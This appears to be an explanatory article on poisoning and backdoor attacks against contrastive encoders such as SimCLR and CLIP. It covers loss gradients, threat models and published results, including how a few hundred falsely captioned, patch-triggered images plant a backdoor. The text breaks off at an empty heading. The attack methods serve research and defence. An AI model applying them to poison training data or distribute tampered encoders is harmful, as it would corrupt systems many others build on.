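# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on contrastive pre-training: how the SimCLR and CLIP objectives are exploited

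## What are contrastive pre-training, poisoning and backdoors?

Contrastive pre-training teaches a neural network to represent images, or images and text, without human labels. The training data are pairs of items that belong together, such as two crops of one photograph or a photograph and its caption. The network maps each item to a vector, and training moves the vectors of a pair close together and keeps those of unrelated items apart. Developers then build other systems on the trained network, often with few or no labelled examples of their own.

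The training data usually come from the open web, and a few large organisations train networks that many others download. An attacker can therefore tamper with the data or publish a tampered network. Poisoning is the general name for interference during training. It can create a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a signal the attacker chose. The network otherwise behaves normally.

### Encoders and the pairs they learn from

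An encoder is a network that turns an image or a piece of text into a vector, called its embedding. Developers usually scale embeddings to length one, so that only direction matters, and compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A good encoder produces a high cosine for two photographs of dogs and a low one for a photograph of a dog and one of a lorry, without being given the word "dog".

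SimCLR, the image-only method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, creates two views of each training image. It makes each view by randomly cropping the image, resizing the crop, distorting its colours and blurring it, with fresh random choices each time. The two views of one image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs. A batch of N images yields 2N views, so each view has one partner and 2(N − 1) negatives, or 16,382 negatives at the largest batch size in the paper. The loss, whose formula comes in the next section, rewards the network for picking out each view's partner from among the negatives.

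SimCLR distorts colours because crops of one photograph tend to share a range of colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. Without the distortion, a network can match crops by colour and learn little about what the picture contains. A planted pattern that appears in both views can serve as the same kind of shortcut.

SimCLR computes its loss on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which sits on top of the encoder. Developers discard the head after training and keep the encoder.

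For CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each image forms a positive pair with its own caption and a negative pair with every other caption in the batch. A batch contains 32,768 images with their captions, which gives more than a billion negative pairs. People wrote most of these captions, but not as labels for a classifier, and no annotator checked that each caption fits its image.

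### From embedding to prediction

An encoder needs a separate classifier to assign labels to images. The usual choice is a linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, run labelled images through it, and fit a linear classifier to the resulting embeddings. They use the probe's accuracy to measure how good the embeddings are. Some attack papers train a slightly larger classifier in the same way, with one or two hidden layers.

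Zero-shot classification requires a text encoder but no labelled images, so it works with CLIP but not with SimCLR alone. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder embeds each description. The image encoder then embeds the picture, and the predicted class is the one whose description embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding.

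Neither method changes the encoder. The classifier's only input is the embedding, so a picture whose embedding falls among those of dogs is labeled "dog" whatever it shows. An attacker who can control certain embeddings therefore does not need to alter the classifier.

### What poisoning can aim at

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts poisoning by the attacker's goal. Three goals matter here.

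Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify one particular, unaltered input. In a CLIP example from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), the attacker adds copies of one chosen photograph to the training data with captions about basketball. If the attack works, the model labels that photograph "basketball" and labels other photographs as it would have without the attack.

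A backdoor attack works on any input that carries a trigger, which may be a patch, a pattern or a phrase. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to those inputs. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) pasted a small coloured square onto training photographs of Rottweilers. A classifier built on the resulting encoder tended to label other pictures as Rottweilers when they carried the same square. NIST points out that this kind of attack requires influence at both training and test time, since someone must also put the trigger into the test input. This limits the attack, though a sticker on a physical object may be enough to supply the trigger.

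Availability attacks degrade the encoder in general, rather than targeting a particular class or input. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) presents one such method, Contrastive Poisoning, which adds faint noise to the training images, changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The noise lets an encoder satisfy the contrastive loss without learning what the images contain. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the attack reduced the linear-probe accuracy of a SimCLR encoder from 91.8% to 44.9%. The attacker may be sympathetic, since He and colleagues had in mind people who want to make their photographs useless to companies that scrape them without consent.

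A successful backdoor leaves accuracy on normal inputs unchanged, so ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal it as they would an availability attack. This is why most of the literature on attacks against contrastive pre-training concerns backdoors.

### Why flipped labels do not carry over

A simple backdoor is easy to plant in supervised learning, where every training example has a label. BadNets, the 2017 attack that NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack, put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to the target class. Because the classifier is trained to predict these labels, it learns to associate the patch with the target class.

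SimCLR uses no labels, so an attacker has none to flip. Its positive pairs are two views of the same image, and adding a patched photograph of a cat only trains the encoder to match two views of that patched cat. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) accordingly describes supervised backdoor attacks as often inapplicable to contrastive learning. The nearest supervised equivalent is a clean-label attack, in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. Saha and colleagues worked within that limit by adding the trigger patch only to images of Rottweilers.

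CLIP resembles the supervised case more closely, since a false caption is like a false label, but Carlini and Terzis explain why the resemblance is incomplete. Training on a false pair brings the two embeddings together, and it can do so by moving the image's embedding, the caption's, or both. An attacker who wants images misclassified benefits only if the image encoder changes. Even then, the attacker has influenced only an embedding, and must hope that a classifier someone else builds will put it in the intended class.

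The same obstacle stopped the older availability attacks. He et al. took a leading poison designed for supervised training and found that SimCLR and two related methods still learned useful features from the poisoned images. They attribute this to the poison's noise being clustered by class label, since contrastive training does not use labels. A victim could therefore avoid the attack by pre-training without labels and then fitting a linear classifier.

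It is less clear whether the reverse holds. He et al. report that contrastive poison also damages supervised models, whereas *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) describes it as label-free and ineffective against supervised training. They may disagree partly because Contrastive Poisoning has two versions, one of which requires labels because it gives every image in a class the same noise.

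Clustering is even further from supervised learning. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that sort images into groups without class labels at training time. Because the attacker can't define success as a wrong label, they try to distort the grouping instead.

### Two attackers

A data-poisoning attacker can only add or alter training examples. Saha and colleagues describe an attacker who posts doctored images online and waits for a scraper to collect them. This attacker does not control the architecture, loss, optimiser or training schedule and, in their account, does not need to know them. Zhou and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows the victim's model in full and can design the poison around it, but still cannot change the training code. Researchers commonly assume that the attacker also has some reference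 images, which are ordinary pictures of the target class that guide the design of the poison.

The training-control attacker can change the loss or the weights and then publishes the encoder. In *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), this attacker is either a dishonest provider who trains the encoder or a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and reposts it, for instance on GitHub. Besides the weights, the attacker needs unlabelled images, which need not be the original training data, and at least one reference image of the target class. The attack affects only people who get their encoder from an untrusted source.

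Although the two attackers differ in power, neither sees the labelled data for the downstream task or can interfere with the training of the classifier. They can affect the classifier only through the embeddings, and they have to guess which classes it will include. An attacker who wants stop signs as the target class, for example, has to collect a picture or two of stop signs and count on a customer building a traffic-sign classifier that includes them.

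### Measuring an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker supplied, |D_p| / |D|, where D is the training set and D_p is the poisoned part. The denominator is worth checking in every paper. Saha and colleagues poisoned about 650 images, which made up 0.5% of their training set but half of all the images in the target class. He and colleagues use a default rate of 100% in their availability experiments, which is a reasonable assumption for people protecting their own pictures but unrealistic for an intruder.

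The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class. Targeted poisoning has only one input to test, so Carlini and Terzis train 32 models and report the share of poisoned models that assign the chosen label to the chosen image. Saha and colleagues instead report the number of triggered validation images that the classifier wrongly assigns to the target class.

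A success rate means little without its baseline, the rate at which the same trigger yields the target class when the encoder is clean. The baseline is above zero because some triggered images already belong to the target class and others are misclassified into it. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the baseline was 10.38% on STL10, which has ten classes, but 37.53% on SVHN, a set of house-number digits, because the target digit was the most common one. The trigger can also raise the baseline. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, tested an earlier attack whose poisoned images resembled the target class so strongly that 80 to 90% of them were classified as that class even without a backdoor.

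Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants the poisoned encoder to match a clean one on this measure, so that routine testing doesn't reveal the attack.

Papers define "backdoored accuracy" differently, so their figures are not always comparable. Jia and colleagues use the term for the accuracy on clean inputs of a classifier built on the poisoned encoder, and "clean accuracy" for that of a classifier built on the clean encoder. *GhostEncoder* (2023), a later attack on published encoders, keeps their definitions. In the Noisy Alignment paper, "backdoored accuracy" must refer to accuracy on triggered inputs, because it falls as the attack succeeds. In one experiment, clean accuracy is 68.3%, backdoored accuracy is 12.2% and attack success is 84.8%. A backdoored accuracy of 12% would therefore indicate a successful attack in that paper, but a botched one under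 Jia and colleagues' definition.

| Measure | Encoder | Test inputs | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Poisoned | Triggered | Share assigned to the target class |
| Baseline success rate | Clean | Triggered | Share assigned to the target class |
| Clean accuracy | Clean or poisoned | Without trigger | Share labelled correctly |
| "Backdoored accuracy" in Jia and colleagues | Poisoned | Without trigger | Share labelled correctly |
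| "Backdoored accuracy" in Chen and colleagues (Noisy Alignment) | Poisoned | Triggered | Share labelled correctly |

### The papers of 2021

NIST traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Poisoning reached contrastive pre-training in 2021. In May, Saha and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and the University of California, Davis, posted a paper on attacks against encoders trained on images alone. They tested methods closely related to SimCLR, such as MoCo v2 and BYOL, but not SimCLR itself. Carlini and Terzis, at Google, followed in June with targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks on CLIP. In both papers, the attacker could only supply data.

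In August, Jia and colleagues at Duke University studied an attacker with direct access to the encoder. They used their own SimCLR encoders and OpenAI's released CLIP image encoder. Their paper and the one from May each claim to be the first on backdoors in self-supervised learning, the broader family of label-free methods that includes contrastive pre-training. A later version of the May paper lists the other two papers as concurrent work.

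## What do the SimCLR and CLIP losses reward?

SimCLR and CLIP both train the network to match an item with its declared partner in a list of candidates, exactly one of which is that partner. The network divides a total probability of 1 among the candidates, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the partner's probability. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0.

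Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals named this loss InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). They used it to train networks to pick out the true continuation of a speech recording, or the true lower part of a photograph, from random alternatives. Radford and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 paper on metric learning, which called it the multi-class N-pair loss.

### The SimCLR loss and its projection head

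In a batch of N images, and so 2N views, the loss for a view i whose partner is view j is

ℓᵢⱼ = −log ( exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) )

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between zᵢ and zⱼ, the vectors the network produces for the two views. The sum runs over all 2N − 1 views other than i, including the partner. The temperature τ is a positive number that divides every similarity. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which makes them positive, and divides each by the sum, which turns them into shares that add up to 1. SimCLR also computes the loss with i and j exchanged, and averages over all 2N views. If all similarities are equal, as they roughly are for a network that does not yet distinguish images, each candidate's share is 1/(2N − 1), and the loss at SimCLR's largest batch size is about 9.7.

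The vector zᵢ is not the encoder's own output. In the standard SimCLR set-up the encoder turns a view into a vector hᵢ of 2,048 numbers, and the projection head turns hᵢ into a vector zᵢ of 128 numbers:

zᵢ = W₂ · max(0, W₁hᵢ)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of trainable weights, and the maximum sets negative entries to zero. The loss compares the z vectors, but developers keep h.

SimCLR applies its loss to z, but later tasks use h. Chen and colleagues found that a linear probe on h beats one on z by more than 10 percentage points. They suspected that the loss removes useful information from z. It rewards matching z vectors for a photograph and its recoloured copy, and the vectors can match only if they lose information about colour. To test this, they added rotation to the training distortions, then trained small classifiers to guess how far an image had been turned. The classifiers were right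 67.6% of the time from h but only 25.6% from z, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

Theorists have since offered similar explanations. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) argues that a good projection head filters out information the contrastive objective does not need. Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, treats the head as a layer that compresses the directions in which views of one image differ, so the encoder doesn't have to. In Chaudhry's example, a classifier tells cat breeds apart by coat colour. Without a projection head, training with colour distortion would teach the encoder to ignore coat colour.

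The projection head can also limit an attacker's influence on the victim's classifier. A poisoned pair can satisfy the loss completely once its two z vectors agree, even if the h vectors, which the classifier uses, remain some way apart.

### The CLIP loss

For a batch of N image–caption pairs, write sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. These similarities form an N × N grid with the true pairs on its diagonal. The loss is

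L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ ( log ( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log ( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) )

The first logarithm, the image-to-text half, sums along a row of the grid, so it scores image i's own caption against every other caption. The second, the text-to-image half, sums down a column, so it scores caption i's own image against every other image. Both halves use the same N positive pairs.

Each CLIP encoder ends in a single linear map into the shared space, with no nonlinear projection head. Radford and colleagues noticed no difference in training efficiency when they left it out. Zero-shot classification uses the output of the linear map, so a false caption in training directly affects the vectors that the classifier compares. In SimCLR, the loss affects the representation used downstream only through a projection head that is discarded after training.

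SimCLR also differs from CLIP in its temperature τ, which is chosen by hand in SimCLR but learned along with the weights in CLIP. CLIP's τ starts at 0.07 and is not allowed to fall below 0.01, because training became unstable without this limit.

### The gradient

To see what training does to a pair, take a single item. Let s₊ be its similarity to its declared partner and sₖ its similarity to negative k. The loss for that item is

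ℓ = −s₊/τ + log ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) )

Differentiating the first term with respect to s₊ gives −1/τ. Differentiating the logarithm with respect to any similarity gives that candidate's exponential divided by the whole sum, times 1/τ. The exponential over the sum is just the candidate's softmax share p. So the gradients are

- for the partner, ∂ℓ/∂s₊ = (p₊ − 1)/τ
- for each negative, ∂ℓ/∂sₖ = pₖ/τ

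Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the similarity to the partner, whose gradient is negative, and lowers the similarity to every negative, whose gradient is positive. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) points out that the partner's gradient is as large as those of all the negatives combined, because the shares add up to 1.

The loss pulls an item toward its declared partner more strongly when the partner is further from it relative to the other candidates, because the partner's share, p₊, depends on all the similarities in the batch. The pull approaches a maximum of 1/τ as p₊ falls to zero.

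This makes sense for a correctly matched pair, because if a photograph sits far from its own caption, the network has not yet learned the match. But a mismatched pair usually starts far apart too, and the formula is the same for both.

### A cat captioned "banana"

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a cat and captions it "banana". The batch also contains the captions "cat" and "dog", which belong to other pictures. The network already recognises cats fairly well, so the photograph's embedding is closest to that of "cat". With τ = 0.1, the image-to-text half of the loss is calculated as follows.

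| Caption | Similarity s | exp(s/τ) | Share p | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "banana" (declared partner) | 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | −8.9 |
| "cat" | 0.3 | 20.09 | 0.79 | +7.9 |
| "dog" | 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | +1.1 |

The loss is −log 0.1065, or about 2.24. The false pair pulls the image toward "banana" with a force close to the maximum of 10 that the temperature allows. It also pushes the image away from "cat", the correct caption, more than seven times as hard as from "dog". The push away from "cat" is stronger because the network already associates the picture with a cat.

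If the same photograph had come with the caption "cat", the loss would have been 0.24 and the pull 2.1. The false caption's pull is therefore about four times as strong as the true one's at this stage of training.

Suppose training then raises the similarity to "banana" to 0.5 and lowers the similarity to "cat" to 0.1, while "dog" stays at 0.1. The share of "banana" is now 0.96, the loss is about 0.04, and the pull has dropped to 0.35. A zero-shot classifier with these three descriptions would label the photograph "banana", although the embeddings of the photograph and its caption are still far apart, at an angle of 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.5).

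The arithmetic leaves out that training can move the caption's embedding as well as the image's, and that every image passes through the same weights. Thousands of correctly captioned cat images therefore pull those weights the other way. A network can satisfy both sets of pairs by responding to the trigger, which the false pairs have in common. The number of false captions this takes has to be found by experiment, as the next section covers.

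### What the temperature changes

A negative's share of the total push is proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its similarity to the anchor and τ is the temperature. When τ is small, small differences in similarity therefore produce large differences in share.

| Temperature | Pull toward "banana" | Push from "cat" | Push from "dog" | "Cat" push ÷ "dog" push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 0.35 | 55 |
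| 0.1 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 1.5 |

The last column matters more than the absolute sizes because optimisers such as Adam, which CLIP uses, rescale their steps. At a temperature of 0.05, the loss directs nearly all of its push at the nearest wrong caption, while at 0.5 it pushes both wrong captions away with similar force.

Wang and Liu examined both extremes of τ. As τ approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and a network they trained on this limiting loss learned nothing useful. As τ grows very large, all negatives count equally, and the resulting encoder performed well below the ordinary one. It became competitive again when they explicitly selected the closest negatives, so the emphasis on close negatives appears to account for much of the loss's benefit. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they compared losses. Their softmax loss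 reached 63.9% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two alternatives that do not weight negatives by closeness reached about 51%, or about 58% with some selection of close negatives.

The nearest negatives, though, are often pictures of the same kind of thing. Two photographs of Rottweilers are negatives for each other, and a very low temperature pushes them strongly apart. Wang and Liu call this the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. Spreading embeddings out makes them easier to separate, but spreading them too far breaks up the natural groups. In SimCLR, τ = 0.1 gave a probe accuracy of 64.4%, against 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1. The network picked the right partner most often in training at τ = 0.05 (90.5% of the time, against 87.8% at 0.1), even though this produced a worse encoder than τ = 0.1.

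Batch size also affects the choice of temperature. If an image in a CLIP batch has 32,767 wrong captions that are all orthogonal to it, then at τ = 0.1 the correct caption gets a share of only 0.40, even if it points in exactly the same direction as the image. At τ = 0.01, a cosine of about 0.10 is enough for a share of one half. A learned temperature therefore lets CLIP reach a low loss with modest similarities.

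### Alignment and uniformity

A batch loss mixes pulls and pushes, which makes it hard to see what kind of embedding space it favours. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, separated the two effects. Embeddings of length one lie on the surface of a sphere, usually in many dimensions. Alignment is the closeness of partners on that sphere, and uniformity is how evenly the embeddings as a whole cover it. Writing f(x) for the embedding of x, they measure each with a quantity for which lower values are better:

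- alignment loss = the average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α over positive pairs (x, y), with α > 0
- uniformity loss = log of the average of exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over independently drawn x and y, with t > 0

For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 f(x)·f(y), so with α = 2 the alignment loss falls as the cosine similarity of partners rises. In the banana example, the squared distance between photograph and caption falls from 1.8 to 1.0.

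Their main theorem concerns what happens as the number of negatives, M, goes to infinity at a fixed temperature. After subtracting log M, which grows with the number of candidates, the contrastive loss approaches

−(1/τ) · E( f(x)·f(y) ) + E( log E′( exp( f(x′)·f(x)/τ ) ) )

E averages over the data (over positive pairs in the first term), and E′ averages over randomly drawn items x′. An encoder minimises the first term only if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that it maps the two items in each positive pair to the same point. If perfectly uniform encoders exist, they minimise the second term. As the number of negatives M grows, the gap between the loss and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

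Wang and Isola also trained encoders directly on the alignment and uniformity measures, and these encoders performed as well as contrastive ones or better. This supports the view that the two properties account for most of what the contrastive loss achieves. The two goals conflict on real data, because the views of a finite set of images cannot both collapse to one point per image and cover the sphere evenly.

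The declared pairs appear only in the first term, so a poisoner's false pair enters the loss through alignment. The second term spreads the embeddings out and depends on where they lie, regardless of how they are paired. A later section discusses whether this spreading helps or hinders an attack.

CLIP fits the picture less neatly. Perfect alignment would put a photograph of a cat on the same point as the word "cat", but researchers have found that CLIP's images and texts occupy separate regions of the sphere, a phenomenon called the modality gap. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, account for it by analysing a finite number of pairs with a trainable temperature. In that setting the image-to-text half of InfoNCE can approach zero as soon as each image has a threshold bᵢ and a margin m > 0 such that

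- its similarity to its own caption is at least bᵢ + m
- its similarity to every other caption is at most bᵢ − m

The SimCLR and CLIP losses only require partners to be more similar to each other than to non-partners. This also makes an attack easier, because a triggered photograph only has to be closer to the target caption in embedding space than to the competing captions. Zero-shot classification uses the same comparison to choose a label.

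### No check on the pairing

Neither loss has a term for what an image shows or what a caption means. Both are computed from similarities and a list of pairs, and they treat that list as correct. Wang and Liu illustrate this with four images on a sphere. Swapping two of them, along with their views, leaves the loss unchanged, even if the swap separates two similar animals. In their account, image encoders still group similar things because heavy distortion and the network's capacity for abstraction favour such groupings. These are tendencies of the training set-up that the loss does not enforce.

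Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the ideal exponentiated score for an item c and a candidate x is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), which is how often x accompanies c relative to how often x occurs overall. Both probabilities are those of the training data, including the poison. Suppose one caption in 10,000 mentions bananas, but every photograph with a certain trigger has such a caption because the attacker supplied them all. The ratio for a triggered photograph and a banana caption is then 10,000, so an encoder that solves the training problem perfectly must score that pair very highly. The association between trigger and caption is therefore part of the correct solution. Whether it extends to triggered photographs outside the training set depends on how the network generalises.

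Many false pairs occur without an attacker. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust*, a 2025 paper, describes two kinds in web data: images paired with texts that do not match them, and matching images and texts that are not paired. The "cat" caption in the worked example is of the second kind, because it describes the image well but the loss counts it as a negative.

*Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views* (Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues, 2022) traces the harm from mismatched partners to the gradient. InfoNCE gives the most weight to partners with low similarity, which speeds up learning on clean data but favours the pairs most likely to be wrong. The paper's alternative, Robust InfoNCE, has a setting q between 0 and 1 and behaves like InfoNCE when q is near 0. At q = 1, the pull on a partner grows with similarity, in proportion to exp(s₊/τ). For the cat photograph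 at τ = 0.1, the false caption would then pull 7.4 times more weakly than a true one, whereas under InfoNCE it pulls about four times harder. However, correct pairs that the network has yet to learn also receive little weight, and Chuang and colleagues settle on values of q from 0.1 to 0.5. They designed the method for accidental noise, and an attacker who can choose the false pairs is a harder case.

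SimCLR is less exposed to false pairing than CLIP because the developer's software makes the pairs. That leaves attackers with the shortcut described earlier, a planted pattern that appears in both views.

### BYOL, SimSiam and SigLIP

Some related methods drop the negatives, which risks collapse. In collapse, the encoder gives every image the same vector, so all partners match perfectly but the encoder is useless. SimCLR and CLIP rule this out by pushing negatives apart.

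BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, uses two copies of the network. The online copy sees one view and uses a small extra network, called the predictor, to predict the target copy's output for the other view. The loss is 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target output. Gradients update only the online copy, and the target copy's weights are a slowly moving average of the online weights. Collapsed solutions still exist, but Grill and colleagues never saw training converge to one, and they hypothesize that such solutions are unstable. A linear probe on BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR with an encoder of the same size.

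SimSiam, introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020), simplifies the method further by removing the moving average, so both views pass through the same encoder. It keeps the predictor on one side and blocks gradients on the other (stop-gradient). The encoder reached 67.7% accuracy with stop-gradient and 0.1% without it, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

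The derivative of BYOL's loss with respect to the partner similarity s is −2 for every s, and SimSiam's is also constant, so unlike InfoNCE, neither method puts extra weight on distant partners. Both still take the pairing as given, and because they use no negatives, their losses measure only partner similarity.

SigLIP keeps the negatives but drops the competition among them. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, score every image–caption combination as a separate yes-or-no question:

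L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( yᵢⱼ (t·sᵢⱼ + b) )

The label yᵢⱼ is +1 for a declared pair and −1 otherwise, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a score into a probability. The multiplier t corresponds to 1/τ. The bias b reflects how rare true pairs are, since a batch of about 16,000 images has 268 million wrong combinations. Both t and b are learned, starting from t = 10 and b = −10.

With those starting values, the cat photograph's gradients, before the division by N, are about −10 for "banana", +0.009 for "cat" and +0.001 for "dog". Compared with InfoNCE, the pull toward the false caption is slightly stronger and the push away from the true one is almost zero. These numbers change as training adjusts t and b, but the pull never depends on the other captions in the batch.

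Zhai and colleagues tested the sigmoid and softmax losses on corrupted data by replacing images with noise, replacing captions with random tokens, and shuffling some of the pairs. Models trained with the sigmoid loss continued to outperform softmax models as the corruption increased. This is only weak evidence about deliberate poisoning, because random errors push a model in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker's false captions all push it the same way.

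Google's *SigLIP 2* (2025) keeps the sigmoid loss and adds an equally weighted loss for generating captions and locating objects. The captioning part gives the image encoder a second training signal, but that signal also comes from the text that accompanied the image.

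## How do false captions plant a trigger in CLIP?

Carlini and Terzis found that a few hundred false captions can plant a trigger in a CLIP model trained on 3 million pairs, even though millions of true captions train the same weights. As few as three can change how the model labels one chosen photograph. They took the attack from supervised learning with few changes, mainly to how the captions are chosen.

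### One photograph, many captions

In the basketball attack described earlier, each poisoned pair joins the chosen photograph x′ to a different caption that mentions basketball:

P = { (x′, c) : c in the caption set }

The size of the caption set determines how much poison there is.

Carlini and Terzis built caption sets in two ways. The simpler method is to search the training data for captions that contain the target class's name. Some of these captions describe something else, such as "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home", but most are close enough for the attack to work. The second method is to insert the name into the 80 description templates that CLIP's developers wrote for zero-shot classification, which gives phrases such as "a toy basketball". The second method assumes that the attacker knows how the victim will phrase the class descriptions.

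### Which embedding moves?

Training can fit a false pair by moving either embedding, but the attacker needs the photograph's embedding to move. If the attacker used only one caption, the model could fit the pair by moving the caption's embedding and leaving the photograph's where it was. The embeddings of other sentences about basketball, including the classifier's own description, might hardly move, and the photograph would keep its correct label. With many different captions, the model would have to move all of their embeddings, and Carlini and Terzis argue that it is simpler to move the photograph's.

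The structure of the loss supports this. Captions copied from the training data also appear there with their own images, which pull them back. The target photograph has no true caption in the training data, because Carlini and Terzis took it from a separate validation set. The pulls on the photograph also add up. Let f be the image encoder and g the text encoder. If the captions stay fixed, the alignment part of the loss depends on

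Σₖ f(x′)·g(cₖ) = f(x′)·Σₖ g(cₖ)

which is largest when the photograph's embedding points in the average direction of the captions. Averaging keeps what the captions share, which is the basketball, and dilutes what they don't, such as the rural home.

A small calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose any two basketball captions have a cosine of ρ. A photograph placed at the average direction of K captions then has a similarity of

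ρ√K / √(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

to a new basketball caption that the attacker never used. With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.50 for one caption, 0.61 for three and 0.70 for 35. Real captions are less regular, and the negatives in each batch also affect where the photograph ends up. Still, varied captions make the false label more likely to carry over to the description that the zero-shot classifier uses.

### Many photographs, one trigger

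To plant a backdoor, the attacker replaces the single photograph with many different ones and pastes the trigger t onto each:

P = { (xᵢ ⊕ t, c) : c in the caption set }

The photographs otherwise show unrelated things, which leaves the trigger as the one feature they reliably share.

Carlini and Terzis placed a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard patch on 224 × 224 pixel images, covering about 0.5% of each image. They took the backdoor captions only from the training data, so the attacker did not need to know the classifier's descriptions.

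### Three pairs in 3 million

The experiments used two sets of captioned web images: Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and a subset of YFCC (15 million pairs). The image encoder was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Carlini and Terzis trained each model for 30 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 1,024. They chose the target photographs at random, and the target classes at random from ImageNet's 1,000.

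The experiments used 32 models per setting. One model can hold several targeted attacks at once but only one backdoor, so testing three backdoor poisoning rates took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours.

With three false pairs among the 3 million, the zero-shot classifier gave the chosen photograph the chosen label 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. On YFCC, the attack succeeded 20% of the time at the same poisoning rate of 0.0001%, or 15 false pairs among 15 million. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, where only some training examples have labels, needed a rate of 0.1%.

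The backdoor required more poisoned images. With 300 triggered images, or 0.01% of the data, it succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on clean images.

*Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), a paper on defending CLIP, cites a poisoning rate of 0.0001% as enough for targeted attacks to succeed, although at that rate they failed more often than they worked. In the paper's own experiments, undefended models trained with up to 0.05% poison gave the attacker's label in as many as 93.75% of targeted attacks. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the similarities of false pairs were indistinguishable from those of true pairs after a single epoch, whereas supervised attacks usually take several. This is plausible because the gradient of the loss pulls hardest on a paired image and caption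 that start far apart.

### The backdoor z-score

Training 32 models for every setting was too expensive for finer comparisons. Carlini and Terzis therefore switched to a less noisy measure, which is how much the trigger makes unrelated images resemble each other. In a model with 0.01% poison, two ordinary images had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 on average, and two images with the trigger had one of 0.78. The backdoor z-score expresses this gap relative to the normal spread:

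z = (mean similarity of triggered pairs − mean similarity of clean pairs) / standard deviation of clean pairs

Carlini and Terzis report a gap of five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.14. The formula in their paper divides by the variance instead, apparently by mistake, which would give a score of about 37.

Eight models per setting were enough for this measure. Carlini and Terzis justify it by showing that the chance of two images sharing a label rises exponentially with their similarity. However, the score does not depend on the target class. It would be just as high if the triggered images clustered somewhere the attacker did not intend, so it measures how strongly the encoder responds to the trigger but not which label results.

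*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) compared the embedding of each image with that of a copy containing the trigger, which was faint noise blended over the whole picture. The average squared distance between the two embeddings was 0.4 in a clean model (a cosine of 0.80) and 1.62 in a poisoned model (a cosine of 0.19), so the trigger outweighed most of the picture's content in the poisoned model.

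The target class in their experiments was "banana", but the triggered images were not embedded close to photographs of bananas. The average distance between the two groups was 1.5, a cosine similarity of 0.25. The triggered images were closer to the description of a banana than to the descriptions of other classes, which is all that zero-shot classification requires. This may help explain why Carlini and Terzis found some backdoors that worked in zero-shot classification but failed with a linear probe (discussed in a later section).

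### Where the patch goes and how large it is

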